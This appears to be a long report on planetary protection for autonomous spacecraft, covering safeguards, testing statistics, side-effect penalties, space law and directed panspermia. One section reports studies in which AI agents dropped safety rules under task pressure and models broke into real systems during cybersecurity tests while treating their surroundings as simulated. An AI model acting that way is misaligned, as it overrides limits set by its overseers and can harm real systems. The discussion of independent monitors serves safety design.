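A monitor adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the main software. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering, reports that the main concern about such shared failures in digital controls for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The usual defence is to design the copies differently.

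Perseverance's team faced a related problem with Global Localization, which runs on a fast commercial chip that wasn't built to withstand radiation. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that under harsh radiation the chip would have about 4,300 uncorrected memory errors a day. The rover therefore calculates its position twice, restarts the chip in between, and has its main computer compare the answers.

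In January 2025 the two answers differed by one millimetre, and the rover rejected them. The team first suspected a single stray radiation hit, but later runs pointed to permanently damaged memory. The comparison exposed the damage only because the damage affected the two runs differently; if it had shifted both answers by the same amount, they would have matched. Similarly, a monitor that takes its map and position from the main software shares any errors in them, so it could approve a drive into a special region.

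### Approval from Earth

Engineers can make a spacecraft wait for people's approval before it does something that can't be undone. Perseverance works this way after it grinds a patch of rock. Two of its instruments then have to come within a few centimetres of the surface, and grinding sometimes cracks or shifts the rock. Verma and colleagues explain that the rover therefore always waits for people to examine the new surface before it places the instruments. The rule is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the software detecting anything unusual.

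A probe's designers can list in advance the acts that need approval, such as drilling below a set depth, and have a separate program block them until a code arrives from Earth. This would be better than relying on the probe's AI to ask for approval, because AI agents can be poor at knowing when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small language models to use software tools and tested them on tasks where it was unclear which contact was meant. None of the trained versions learned to ask.

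People can approve a bad action if the spacecraft sends them too little information. A simulation like the one JPL's engineers used to check Claude's routes can reveal a dangerous command, but not brine that is missing from its model.

Approval also takes time. If each request from Europa took 12 hours, including the signals and the discussion, ten requests would use up five days of a 20-day mission. The team would be tempted to approve a whole week of drilling at once, which would again leave the software to make the choices within that week. During a landing, the spacecraft can't safely wait for approval.

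### Orbits and hardware that fail safely

Some spacecraft stay within their contamination limits even if everything aboard stops working. A Mars orbiter can fly high enough to stay in orbit for decades without any commands, and Cassini's last orbits would have taken it into Saturn even if its engine had not fired again.

Designers can apply the same idea to machines on the ground. A spring could close the cover over a sterile drill whenever the power fails. A melt probe could hang from a tether too short to reach warm ice. In the earlier example, the ice warmed past -28°C at a depth of 17 kilometres. A 15-kilometre tether would keep the probe out of that warm layer whatever its software did, but it would not keep the probe out of a pocket of water at five kilometres.

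Passive protection isn't available everywhere. Europa Clipper will have none during its flybys, so the mission has to rely on the spacecraft's reliability and cleanliness. A default can also become outdated, because engineers base it on what scientists know at launch.

The safeguards fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to combine them.

| Safeguard | Does it work if the main software fails? | Does it work if the map is wrong? | Does it work if contact is lost? |
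|---|---|---|---|
| Whole spacecraft cleaned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbidden zones | Not if that software enforces them | No | Yes |
| Planning under a risk limit | No | Only if the model allows for map errors | Yes |
| Independent monitor | Yes, if it shares no faults | Only if a sensor can detect the danger | Yes |
| Approval from Earth | Yes, if a separate lock enforces it | Only if people notice | Yes, if waiting is safe |
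| Passive default | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes |

### How much testing is enough?

A team that relies on software has to show that the software keeps the chance of entry low enough. If n independent trials produce no failures, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the chance of failure in one trial is p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n.

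Engineers would need about 90 simulated missions without an entry to show that the invented rover has less than a 1 in 30 chance per mission of entering a special region. To show that the chance is less than 1 in 30,000 per drive, they would need about 90,000 drives without an entry, which is the same amount of driving. If the rover entered a special region once during the tests, they would need about 142 missions in total. Only simulation could provide that many drives. Curiosity attempted 738 in its first seven years on Mars, and at that rate 90,000 would take more than 850 years.

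The test can be this small because it covers only entry, not contamination. Showing directly that a mission has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars would take about 30,000 missions. The smaller test relies on the 3 in 1,000 figure for the chance of contamination after entry, which driving simulations cannot check.

Global Localization illustrates the rule of three. The team tested it on data from 264 earlier stops, and it found the right position every time. By the rule, this shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent, or 1 in 88. That bound is far higher than 1 in 30,000, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a wrong position wouldn't usually put the rover in a special region.

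The rule also works only if the simulated trials resemble the real ones. Perseverance's team raised the rover's tilt limit in 2024 because simulated drives had looked safe, but the wheels soon slipped more than expected on a steep slope. The rover's planning software predicted slip from tilt, using a single table for every kind of ground, and the slope was loose sand. The team has since prepared separate tables for different terrain. The rover lost only time, because a separate slip limit stopped it. A simulator that left out shallow brine could produce 90 perfect missions and make a team just as confident in an unsafe system, with no equivalent of the slip limit to stop the spacecraft.

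The trials must also be independent. If all 90 simulated missions use the same map, they test the driving 90 times but the map only once. The same is true of a bug in a position program that every run shares. Engineers can vary the maps, sensor errors and soil between runs, but only in ways they think of. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says that design, testing and verification each add evidence, but none alone can guarantee that a learning system will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated. It recommends adding a monitor and a verified backup controller that work while the system runs.

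### Could software learn to avoid irreversible effects?

Designers could try to make a spacecraft tend to avoid permanent changes in general, rather than give it a list of forbidden places. AI researchers have proposed ways to measure such changes, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward.

One of these measures is relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It compares what the agent could still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about after doing nothing:

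penalty = average over all states s of max(0, Rₛ after doing nothing − Rₛ after the action)

A state is one possible condition of the world, and Rₛ measures how easily the agent could reach it. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent can never again reach a state in which the vase is intact.

Attainable utility preservation uses a set of extra goals instead of a list of states. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give it as:

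score = R(s,a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,a₀)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s,a₀)

R is the reward for the real task, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue extra goal i after taking action a in state s. The action a₀ is usually doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a rover could score 10 and 6 on two extra goals if it waits. If a drive breaks a wheel and cuts those scores to 4 and 2, the penalty is λ × (6 + 4) ÷ 16, or 0.625λ.

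Suppose the rover drives through a patch of brine and leaves bacteria behind. It can still reach every place it could reach before and pursue both goals equally well, so the penalty is zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the futures protected by attainable utility preservation and a related method are "the agent's own options". The formula doesn't include biologists' options, which the contamination greatly reduces.

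Designers could add contamination to the rover's model of the world, so that "this brine is clean" would be a state the rover could lose. But they would then have to tell the software where brine might be and what contaminates it, which is the same information they need to draw a forbidden zone. The new state would also have little effect on an average over thousands of states.

Both measures would also penalise actions that planetary protection allows or requires. A rover may be allowed to drill a rock core, but it can't put the core back as it found it. Sending Cassini into Saturn ended every option the spacecraft had, so either measure would have penalised it heavily, even though the purpose was to avoid contaminating Saturn's moons.

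Overman and Bayati list three weaknesses in the original version of attainable utility preservation: designers must calculate the best possible result for every extra goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. Their own method replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, it kept the rate of violations close to a chosen target. But it does this by making the agent more cautious after each harmful act, and a spacecraft that contaminates an ocean may never detect the harm and can't undo it.

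### Do AI agents keep to limits they are given?

Claude, a language model, has planned two of Perseverance's drives from Earth. The software that drives rovers today isn't a language model, but later missions may carry one aboard. Experiments on Earth suggest that instructing such a model to stay out of special regions would be a weak safeguard by itself.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) finds that AI agents tend to put their task ahead of safety rules when they realize they can't complete it within the limits. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which tests language-model agents in simulated economies, finds that an agent that obeys the rules at first may stop obeying them under sustained pressure. A rover would face similar pressure if its battery were failing and its last target lay beyond a forbidden zone. A test that covered only the easy early months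 of a mission could miss this problem.

Anthropic reported a different weakness in September 2026, after assessing incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real.

Little of this applies to a program like AutoNav, which scores each path and doesn't reason about whether it is in a test. Schiaparelli's landing software also acted on false information about its surroundings, but because of a bad sensor reading that its designers hadn't allowed for. The cybersecurity tests and simulated economies also don't show how often a language model would break a rule on Mars.

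The finding matters for testing a language model before sending it to another world, because nearly all of its practice would take place in simulations. If the model took more risks when it treated its surroundings as simulated, the tests might overstate the risks it would take on Mars. If it still treated its surroundings as simulated on Mars, it might take those risks with a real special region. A monitor with its own map and position sensor would stop the rover at the edge of the zone in either case, because it would check only the rover's position, regardless of the model's reasons for going there.

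## Who is answerable for what an autonomous probe does?

If an autonomous probe contaminates another world, the state responsible for the mission must answer for it under international law. The probe has no legal standing, and the agency or company that runs it answers to the state. The treaties are much less clear about which state is responsible when several took part, what it must do while the probe is out of reach, and whether anyone could claim compensation.

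Lawmakers have always written rules for people and what they do. The space lawyer Frans von der Dunk (2025) describes technology as mostly a way to make human activities more effective or cheaper, but accepts that AI may become an exception.

### The state and the operator

Under ordinary international law, a state is not usually responsible for what a private company does, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes it responsible for all its "national activities" in space, whoever carries them out. The state must also give private missions "authorization and continuing supervision". *Autonomizing Outer Space* (Li, 2025) describes this arrangement as a compromise between Soviet negotiators, who wanted only governments in space, and American ones, who wanted room for companies.

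The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or identify the "appropriate" state that must supervise them. Most scholars think the appropriate state is at least the one with jurisdiction over the spacecraft, normally the state that registered it.

AI can increase the number of states that might be responsible for a spacecraft. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, describes a hypothetical satellite that one state operates with AI from a company in a second state, a server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. One member of the group argued that the developer's state could be responsible, because it may be the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that deploys and controls the spacecraft, and the group left the question open.

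For planetary protection, the operator's state seems a better choice than the developer's. The operator picks the landing site, draws the forbidden zones and decides how much the software may do, while the developer may not know that its program will run near a special region. If a European rover followed a route planned by an American AI model, the European team would still have approved the waypoints. The argument for the developer's state is stronger if the developer can change the program during the mission without asking the operator, though a contract could rule that out.

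A company's own duties come from national law and the terms of its licence. COSPAR can only advise. It can't license, inspect or punish anyone. It offers to review a mission if a state asks, and it recommends that operators give the authorities a "reasoned argument" that they will meet the protection objectives. But according to the space lawyer Leslie Tennen, states have not applied the Policy to private missions in their own regulations.

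### What the duty to consult adds

Article IX also requires a state to consult others before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their exploration. A state that has the same concern about another state's plans may request consultations. If the United States planned to drill into a brine that European scientists hoped to sample, European governments could ask to discuss it first.

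Other states could not stop the drilling, because the treaty gives them no veto. It also sets no deadline for the talks, and the state planning the activity is the first to judge whether interference is likely. Contaminating a place that nobody else plans to visit might not count as interference.

The duty to consult applies to planned activities, but a rover's software might choose a drill site a year after launch and start drilling within minutes. To consult usefully, the state would have to discuss every possible site before launch. Keep-in zones would make that practical because other governments could study the approved areas on a map.

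### Is a contaminated planet damaged?

The 1972 Liability Convention lets one state claim compensation from another for damage caused by a space object. It defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. The "launching states" must pay. These are the states that launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. They must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight even if they were not at fault. In space, the Convention covers only damage to another state's space object, or to people and property aboard it, and the claimant must prove fault.

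| Event | Would the Convention apply? |
|---|---|
| A rover leaves bacteria in a Martian brine | Probably not, because nobody owns the brine |
| The bacteria spoil another state's instrument | Perhaps, if contamination counts as damage and the claimant proves fault |
| A lander crashes into another state's rover | Yes, if the claimant proves fault |
| A returning capsule releases a Martian microbe that makes people ill | Yes, without proof of fault, if the claimant can show that the capsule caused the illness |

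The only claim so far under the Convention concerned contamination. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada argued that making its land unfit for use was damage to property. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada asked for, in a settlement that left the legal question undecided. The case somewhat supports treating contamination as damage, but Canada was claiming for its own territory. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating any part of Mars, so no government could make the same claim for a Martian brine.

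A claim for a spoiled instrument has a better chance, but the claimant would have to show whose bacteria spoiled it. A genetic inventory like the one for Perseverance could help.

The Convention would not help NASA if an American company's lander contaminated a site the agency was studying. In space, it covers only harm that one launching state's object does to another's, so NASA would have to rely on American law.

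A government could instead argue that another state had broken its duty under Article IX to avoid harmful contamination. IISL treats general international law as the fallback where the space treaties are silent, and that law requires a state that breaks an obligation to stop and make what reparation it can. The complaining government would not need to own the contaminated ground, but it would have to show that the contamination was "harmful", a term the treaty doesn't define. Payment also could not remove the contamination from a brine. A diplomatic protest seems more likely than compensation.

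### Whose fault is an autonomous decision?

The Convention doesn't define fault or set a standard of care. Li explains that its drafters deliberately left these out because accidents in space were unlikely at the time and arguing over the definition would have delayed the treaty. He thinks AI makes the omission more serious, since a learning system's decisions can be hard to predict or explain, and several systems may contribute to one accident. He proposes standards of care written for AI and a wider definition of "launching state" that could include those behind the AI.

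Li also questions whether a state should always pay when an AI causes damage on Earth through a decision the state could not control. This part of his argument is less convincing. Li himself says governments accepted liability without fault because spaceflight was dangerous and unpredictable, and because victims would struggle to find out what had gone wrong. Both reasons apply at least as well to software that its own operators can't predict. Ioana Bratu and two colleagues, whose 2021 paper Li cites, see no particular difficulty in holding states absolutely liable for autonomous spacecraft.

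IISL sets out two views of AI failures. One is that they are ordinary software faults, which existing product liability law can deal with. The other is that systems that learn and adapt go beyond what that law was made for. The Schiaparelli crash fits the first view, because investigators could trace it to a sensor reading that the software handled badly. They might not be able to trace a neural network's failure in this way.

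A claimant may not need an explanation of the program's choice to show that a company was at fault. People decide which map a rover carries, how many tests are enough and whether to fit an independent monitor, and they document these decisions. If a company let a program choose drill sites near a special region with no separate check, a court could find the company careless even if nobody could explain why the program chose a particular spot.

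Those documents may be harder to obtain because the operator holds them. *AI in orbit*, an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, warns that a state unable to supervise an opaque AI is less able to prevent fault, which also makes fault harder for a claimant to prove.

### What can "continuing supervision" mean?

Supervision under the treaty can't mean being able to step in at any moment. The American probe Mariner 4 flew past Mars in 1965, two years before the treaty, and a reply to its signals took many minutes to reach it. If supervision required instant control, the treaty would have outlawed missions its drafters already knew about.

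Article VIII says that a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over the objects on its register. Some lawyers ask whether a state gives up that control when it hands decisions to AI. The more natural reading is that the state keeps its legal authority over the spacecraft. The United States, for example, still has that authority over MAVEN, although nobody can command the spacecraft.

At the other extreme, if a state approved a mission once, before launch, and then took no further interest, the word "continuing" would have no meaning. Martin and Freeland note that authorisation and supervision apply to private missions even when they use AI, and call for risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks.

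A state could supervise an autonomous probe by approving limits on its software's decisions, receiving regular records of those decisions, and keeping the power to order changes. This would work well for a rover that reports every day. For a landing that lasts seven minutes, officials can only examine the software beforehand and investigate afterwards.

Regulators would also need to follow changes to the software. Perseverance's team raised the rover's tilt limit and introduced Global Localization years after launch. If a regulator examined only the launch version, the operator might soon be using software that no official had seen.

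The United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space would be an obvious place for governments to agree on what supervision requires. *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy* (Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2017 the committee noted COSPAR's long-standing role in guiding compliance with Article IX. IISL planned to give its findings on AI to the relevant international forums, but as of 5 December 2026 the committee seems not to have adopted any rule or guideline on AI aboard spacecraft.

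### The tardigrades aboard Beresheet

A state can supervise only what it knows about. On 11 April 2019 the Israeli lander Beresheet crashed on the Moon after a command from its controllers set off a chain of faults that shut down the main engine. The non-profit SpaceIL had built it with Israel Aerospace Industries. The lander carried an archive of human knowledge from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit.

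In August the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that the archive also contained thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals famous for surviving harsh conditions. He said the foundation had added them without telling the people responsible for the flight.

At least two governments had duties under Article VI. Israel was responsible for the lander's operator, and the United States was involved because the foundation was American and the rocket took off from Florida. American launch approval includes a review of the payload, but officials who have read only that it includes an archive have little reason to ask whether the archive contains animals.

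The tardigrades probably did no harm. They can't revive without water. In experiments published in 2021, Alejandra Traspas and Mark Burchell fired tardigrades from a gas gun and found that they did not survive impacts at about the speed of the crash. The tardigrades also did not exceed a contamination limit, because the Moon is in Category II, which has no limit on microbes or animals.

The current Policy could easily miss the same payload. For a landing at Beresheet's site, COSPAR asks operators to list only volatile organic materials, leftover propellant and exhaust products. Near the poles they must list every organic material, but only if the spacecraft carries more than a kilogram of it, and a few thousand tardigrades weigh far less. The spore test for Mars landers wouldn't count them either, because a tardigrade doesn't grow into a colony on a dish. COSPAR could close this gap by asking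 operators to declare any organism they carry on purpose.

No AI was involved in smuggling the tardigrades, but an operator describing an autonomous mission has more it could leave out. For example, it could describe its rover's hardware accurately without mentioning that the software may choose where to drill.

### Who reviews a private Mars mission?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews private Mars missions before launch. It licenses launches and re-entries, and it can refuse a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or the country's international obligations. NASA helps the FAA judge whether these missions comply with planetary protection, according to *Final Report of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Knowledge Gaps for Human Mars* (Spry, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The Federal Communications Commission licenses the radio links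 of commercial satellites.

No agency is clearly responsible for enforcing planetary protection after launch. Locke and colleagues, who spoke to more than 50 people for the White House science office, could not establish whether the FAA's launch powers allow it to make a company keep following NASA's protection policy. Some company representatives told them that the policy did not and should not apply to private missions. Most estimates put the cost of compliance at 3 to 14 per cent of a Mars mission's budget, but one company feared it could reach 40 per cent.

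NASA has some influence over companies that use its resources, but it is not a regulator. *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier* (Harris, 2023) notes that these companies need only make "reasonable efforts" to follow COSPAR's guidelines or similar NASA measures on their own missions. American environmental law can require a review of a mission that brings samples back to Earth, but not of one that might contaminate Mars.

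According to Harris, the United States is arguably failing to meet its treaty obligations because it does not effectively supervise private missions. The case is strongest after launch, when software would determine what a rover does. Companies also have reasons to want a regulator. Harris reports that many thought the protection rules were stricter than they are, and that industry representatives suggested naming an agency to clarify the rules. The National Academies and a NASA review board both urged Congress to choose an agency.

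As of 5 December 2026, Congress seems not to have done so. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose a process for authorising missions that Article VI covers but existing regulations do not clearly govern. That process could give private Mars missions a supervisor after launch, if it includes planetary protection. NASA's directive of September 2026 doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns the agency's own requirements.

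Regulators may have a few more years to prepare. In March 2025 Elon Musk said SpaceX's Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In February 2026 he said the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon and would start building one on Mars in about five to seven years. A robot that walked around Mars and handled tools would raise all the questions about onboard decisions, and it is unclear under American law who would supervise it.

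### Do the protection rules cover autonomy?

The COSPAR Policy, including its appendices, contains nothing about onboard autonomy, software or AI. Its closest provision is the definition of "non-nominal" situations, which include equipment failures, unexpected environmental conditions and operator errors. The definition covers a rover that drives into brine because a sensor broke, and perhaps one that finds brine where nobody expected it. It fits poorly when a program works as designed and risks entering a special region to reach valuable rocks beyond it.

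The reports COSPAR recommends also don't have to state whether a person or a program made the decisions that led to any contamination. If COSPAR asked for a log of these decisions, investigators could tell whether the contamination resulted from an inaccurate map or a poor decision.

NASA's rules don't seem to address autonomy directly either. Spry and colleagues list software reliability among the factors analysts assess when estimating the chance that an orbiter will hit Mars. This covers software failures but not the software's own decisions. According to Benardini and colleagues, NASA's procedural requirements for robotic missions were due to expire on 24 September 2026. Whether the agency extends or replaces them, it could use its current review to add rules on autonomy.

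### Could software take the crew member's role?

For human missions to Mars, COSPAR recommends giving one crew member "primary responsibility" for carrying out protection measures that affect the crew. The role presumably goes to someone aboard because of the signal delay between Earth and Mars. Benardini and colleagues report that NASA has cancelled its own interim directive on such missions. The cancellation makes COSPAR's guidelines more important.

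The role covers measures affecting the crew, such as quarantine. It does not clearly put anyone in charge of where a rover drives, and it does not move legal responsibility from the state to the astronaut.

Software could do much of the practical work, such as enforcing forbidden zones and recording every decision. It might even be stricter than an astronaut, who could be tempted to relax a rule that hindered the mission's main goal.

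The clause specifies a crew member, and the responsibility involves more than routine checks. Someone has to interpret the rules in unforeseen cases, explain the decision afterwards and face the consequences of carelessness. A program can't face those consequences, because it has no job or licence to lose. If a program officially held the role, the operator could blame the program and the developer could blame the operator's instructions.

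A robotic mission could instead name a person on Earth who approves the software's limits and every later change to them. The software would enforce those limits between messages, and investigators would know whom to question if the limits were wrong.

Once people are on Mars, they could supervise some robots directly. Spry and colleagues describe a plan in which astronauts stay in a safe zone while a clean rover explores a possible special region, under remote control if necessary. A signal from the base would reach the rover in a fraction of a second, so a crew member could stop the rover before it crossed the boundary. COSPAR would need to widen its clause to make this part of the crew member's job.

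## Would it be right to send life to other worlds on purpose?

Planetary protection treats the arrival of Earth's microbes on another world as a failure, but a few scientists and philosophers have asked whether it could be a mission's purpose. Deliberately sending life to another world is called directed panspermia. Most proposals concern planets around other stars, which astronauts are unlikely to visit.

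### From a theory to a proposal

The idea of sending life to other worlds on purpose began as a theory about how life on Earth started. Crick and Orgel (1973), in *Directed Panspermia*, asked whether another civilisation might have sent the first microbes here in an uncrewed spacecraft. Francis Crick had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Leslie Orgel was a chemist who studied the origin of life. According to Scientific American's *The Origins of Directed Panspermia*, they first presented the idea in 1971 at a conference in Soviet Armenia on communicating with extraterrestrials.

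They argued that if humans might soon be able to infect a lifeless planet around another star, an older civilisation could have infected Earth. There had been enough time for this, because planets like Earth might have existed 6.5 billion years before the solar system formed, and life on Earth took only about 4 billion years to produce a technological society. A spacecraft with a one-tonne payload could carry ten kinds of microbe, with 10¹⁶ cells of each. At a thousandth of the speed of light, such spacecraft could reach most planets in the galaxy within about 100 million years.

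Crick and Orgel admitted that the evidence was weak. Life on Earth shares one genetic code, which would make sense if it all descended from a single imported microbe, but biologists had other explanations. The senders would have gained nothing, so Crick and Orgel guessed that their motive was a kind of "missionary zeal". They thought people might feel the same temptation if convinced that humans were alone in the galaxy. But they ended by warning that "under no circumstances should we risk infecting other planets at the present time".

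The chemist Michael Mautner thinks people should send life to other worlds, as Crick and Orgel imagined others doing. His argument in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* starts from the fact that in all cells, genes specify proteins and proteins help to copy the genes. Organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and spread, so he takes this to be the effective purpose of life. People are part of life and share that purpose, he argues, so they should protect life and spread it. He proposes measuring success in kilograms of living matter multiplied by the years it lasts. The Society for Life in Space, which he coordinated, aimed to launch seeding missions by 2050, according to Centauri Dreams' *Directed Panspermia* (2010).

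The argument is weakest where it moves from what organisms do to what people ought to do. Organisms also behave as if they were trying to starve their competitors, and hardly anyone considers that a duty. The measure also has an odd consequence, because a planet covered in bacteria scores as high as a forest of the same mass. Mautner adds that people may prefer conscious life, but the measure doesn't count it for more. Supporters of seeding don't need this argument, though, because they can simply hold that a galaxy with life in it is better than an empty one.

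### The Genesis project

In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2016) proposes to seed planets that don't stay habitable long enough to evolve complex life by themselves. He means planets that are habitable for between a few hundred million and about 2 billion years. A planet's star may slowly brighten until the planet overheats, for example, or the pull of a giant neighbour may throw it out of its orbit.

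Evolution on Earth took about a billion years to produce modern bacteria and roughly another billion to produce eukaryotes, the more complex cells that make up all plants and animals. More than a billion years then passed before most of the main groups of animals appeared, about 540 million years ago. Gros hopes to give life on another planet a head start of 3 to 4 billion years by sending a probe with a database of genomes and a robotic gene laboratory. On arrival, it would make bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes to suit the planet, then drop them from orbit in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries. The probe itself would make the final decision to start.

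The difficulty is that animals need a lot of oxygen. Microbes can make it by photosynthesis, but rocks absorb it. Gros estimates that life on Earth has produced at least 34 times as much oxygen as the air now contains. He expects most planets to need a few billion years to build up an oxygen-rich atmosphere, if they ever do, and by then a planet of the kind he wants to seed would no longer be habitable. If the planet's crust had already absorbed most of the oxygen it could, the build-up might take only 10 to 100 million years in the best case. The project therefore needs planets that are habitable for a limited time and have crusts like this, and Gros estimates that there are at most a few dozen candidates within 100 light years.

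Even in the best case, the process would be far too slow to prepare a planet for settlers, and Gros says the mission would not be for human benefit. He also considers whether it is right to start life on a planet that will eventually kill it. He answers that being alive has value even though death is certain, but accepts that not everyone will agree.

### Do the rules for Mars make sense at another star?

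In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, Gros (2019) argues that COSPAR's main reason for keeping other worlds clean, to protect future research, hardly applies to planets around other stars. A probe heavy enough to carry a gene laboratory, and slow enough to brake at its destination, might travel at 1,000 kilometres a second and take nearly 1,300 years to reach the nearest star. Gros doubts that anyone would pay for a scientific landing that took so long. He also expects that, long before the probe arrived, scientists would understand the possible origins of life so well that they would learn little from the landing.

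That is a forecast about the whole future of biology, and it could easily be wrong. But it is hard to name an experiment that a seeding mission to a distant planet would spoil in the next thousand years, while a contaminated rover on Mars could spoil one in the next decade.

Life with a separate origin may also have value in itself, which is an ethical reason to protect it. Gros can't dismiss this, because the value of life is his own reason for the project. He would rule out any planet with life that the probe could detect from orbit, and would rule out the whole planetary system if a flyby found complex life on one of its worlds. He is more permissive about planets with only bacteria. He suggests that if the galaxy has billions of them, replacing the bacteria on a few would leave the others free to evolve.

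### The case for seeding

The philosopher Oskari Sivula sets out the argument most carefully. Sivula (2022), in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, builds it from four premises:

1. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last much longer elsewhere, since some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions of years.
2. It is better for life to exist than not.
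3. Life may be rare in the galaxy.
4. Humanity may die out early, and no other species on Earth can send life to another star.

He concludes that humanity has a *prima facie* duty to spread life, meaning a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it.

Sivula supports the second premise by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person on Earth knows that all other living things will die, painlessly, after she does. She could save some of them with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Most people feel she has done something wrong, even though no human is left to harm. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because readers picture her abandoning whales and forests. Fewer might object if she could have saved only a flask of bacteria.

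Supporters also describe seeding as insurance against extinction. It would not save any people, and life on Earth is in less danger than this description suggests. Gros finds it surprisingly hard to think of a single event that would wipe out all multicellular life. Even after the worst known mass extinction, 252 million years ago, the variety of life recovered within about 9 million years. The more pressing danger is that humans will disappear before they send life elsewhere, and they are the only species able to do so before the Sun overheats the planet. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the next century. But Sivula acknowledges that anyone who cares only about people would do better to spend the money on reducing that risk.

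How strong the case is depends, in Sivula's analysis, on what has value in itself and on how common life is.

| What has value in itself | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | The galaxy is full of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case |
| Only complex or feeling creatures | Strong case | Strong case | Weak case |
| All living things | Very strong case | Stronger if variety matters | Unclear |

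Originism could strengthen the weak case in the middle row. It is the view that life sharing an ancestor with humans has special importance, as family does. An originist would want to save Earth's lineage even if the galaxy were full of other life.

Nobody knows which column of the table describes reality, and philosophers disagree about which row is right. Sivula at first treats this uncertainty as a reason to go ahead, because a mission could do enormous good in some of these cases and would mainly waste money in the others. This argument holds only if seeding can't do serious harm.

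### Can anyone show that a planet is lifeless?

Seeding could do such harm if the planet already had life. McKay, Davies and Worden (2022), in *Directed Panspermia Using Interstellar Comets*, suggest putting microbes on comets that are passing through the solar system on their way to other stars. The comets would shed the microbes in their dust. Christopher McKay is also the scientist who wanted explorers to keep any contamination of Mars reversible, and he and his colleagues take the danger to native life seriously. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022) lists four ways in which they think a mission could go wrong:

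- Native life might be too scarce to detect, and the newcomers might wipe it out.
- It might be abundant but produce no sign that anyone recognised.
- The comet might seed a barren planet and then drift on to contaminate an inhabited one.
- Earth's microbes might never touch the native ones but still starve them by using up resources.

No search can rule out the first two, because a failure to find life doesn't prove there is none. Mautner replies that Earth's microbes might merge with native life and produce new biology, so life would benefit either way. The damage rabbits and foxes have done in Australia makes this hard to accept. Gros expects worse if two complex biospheres mix, because immune systems evolve to recognise familiar microbes and might not react to alien ones. In his worst case, microbes would kill almost every plant and animal on the planet.

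A better reply is to choose targets where life can't have started. Mautner suggests very young solar systems, and *SETI in vivo* (2017) notes that seeding places where planets have yet to form practically excludes harm to native life. Seeding could still prevent native life from arising, because if life starts easily, it may be about to start on a newly formed planet when Earth's microbes arrive.

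Gros proposes a different target, planets around red dwarfs. These stars are much brighter when young, so a planet that later has a mild climate may begin extremely hot. Starlight then splits its water vapour, the hydrogen escapes into space and much of the oxygen stays behind. Oxygen may disrupt the chemistry from which life begins, but many existing organisms thrive on it. Such a planet might therefore be habitable but unlikely to produce life of its own. Organisms sent there could also avoid the long wait for oxygen to build up.

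Nobody has confirmed that planets like this exist, and they would be easy to confuse with planets that have life. An astronomer who detected oxygen would have to work out whether it came from split water or from living things. In his earlier paper, Gros had advised against seeding oxygen-rich planets because complex life might develop there on its own.

McKay and his colleagues also mention a "kill switch", a way to destroy the introduced microbes if the planet turned out to have life. Someone or something would have to notice the mistake and trigger the switch in time. Over many generations, mutations might also disable the switch in some microbes, which would then survive.

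Sivula reports that the philosopher Tony Milligan would accept seeding a planet without proof that it is lifeless, if people knew that "the bacteria we send do not constitute a significant threat". How sure they must be could change if human extinction became more likely. This standard is sensible for a calm decision, but people facing extinction would have a strong motive to persuade themselves that they had met it.

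### What could anyone owe a microbe?

All these precautions assume that alien microbes deserve some protection. Most writers on the ethics of extraterrestrial life hold that only creatures that can feel have moral status in themselves, according to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026). No known bacterium has a nervous system or anything that does the same job, so on this view killing a bacterium does not wrong it, on Earth or anywhere else.

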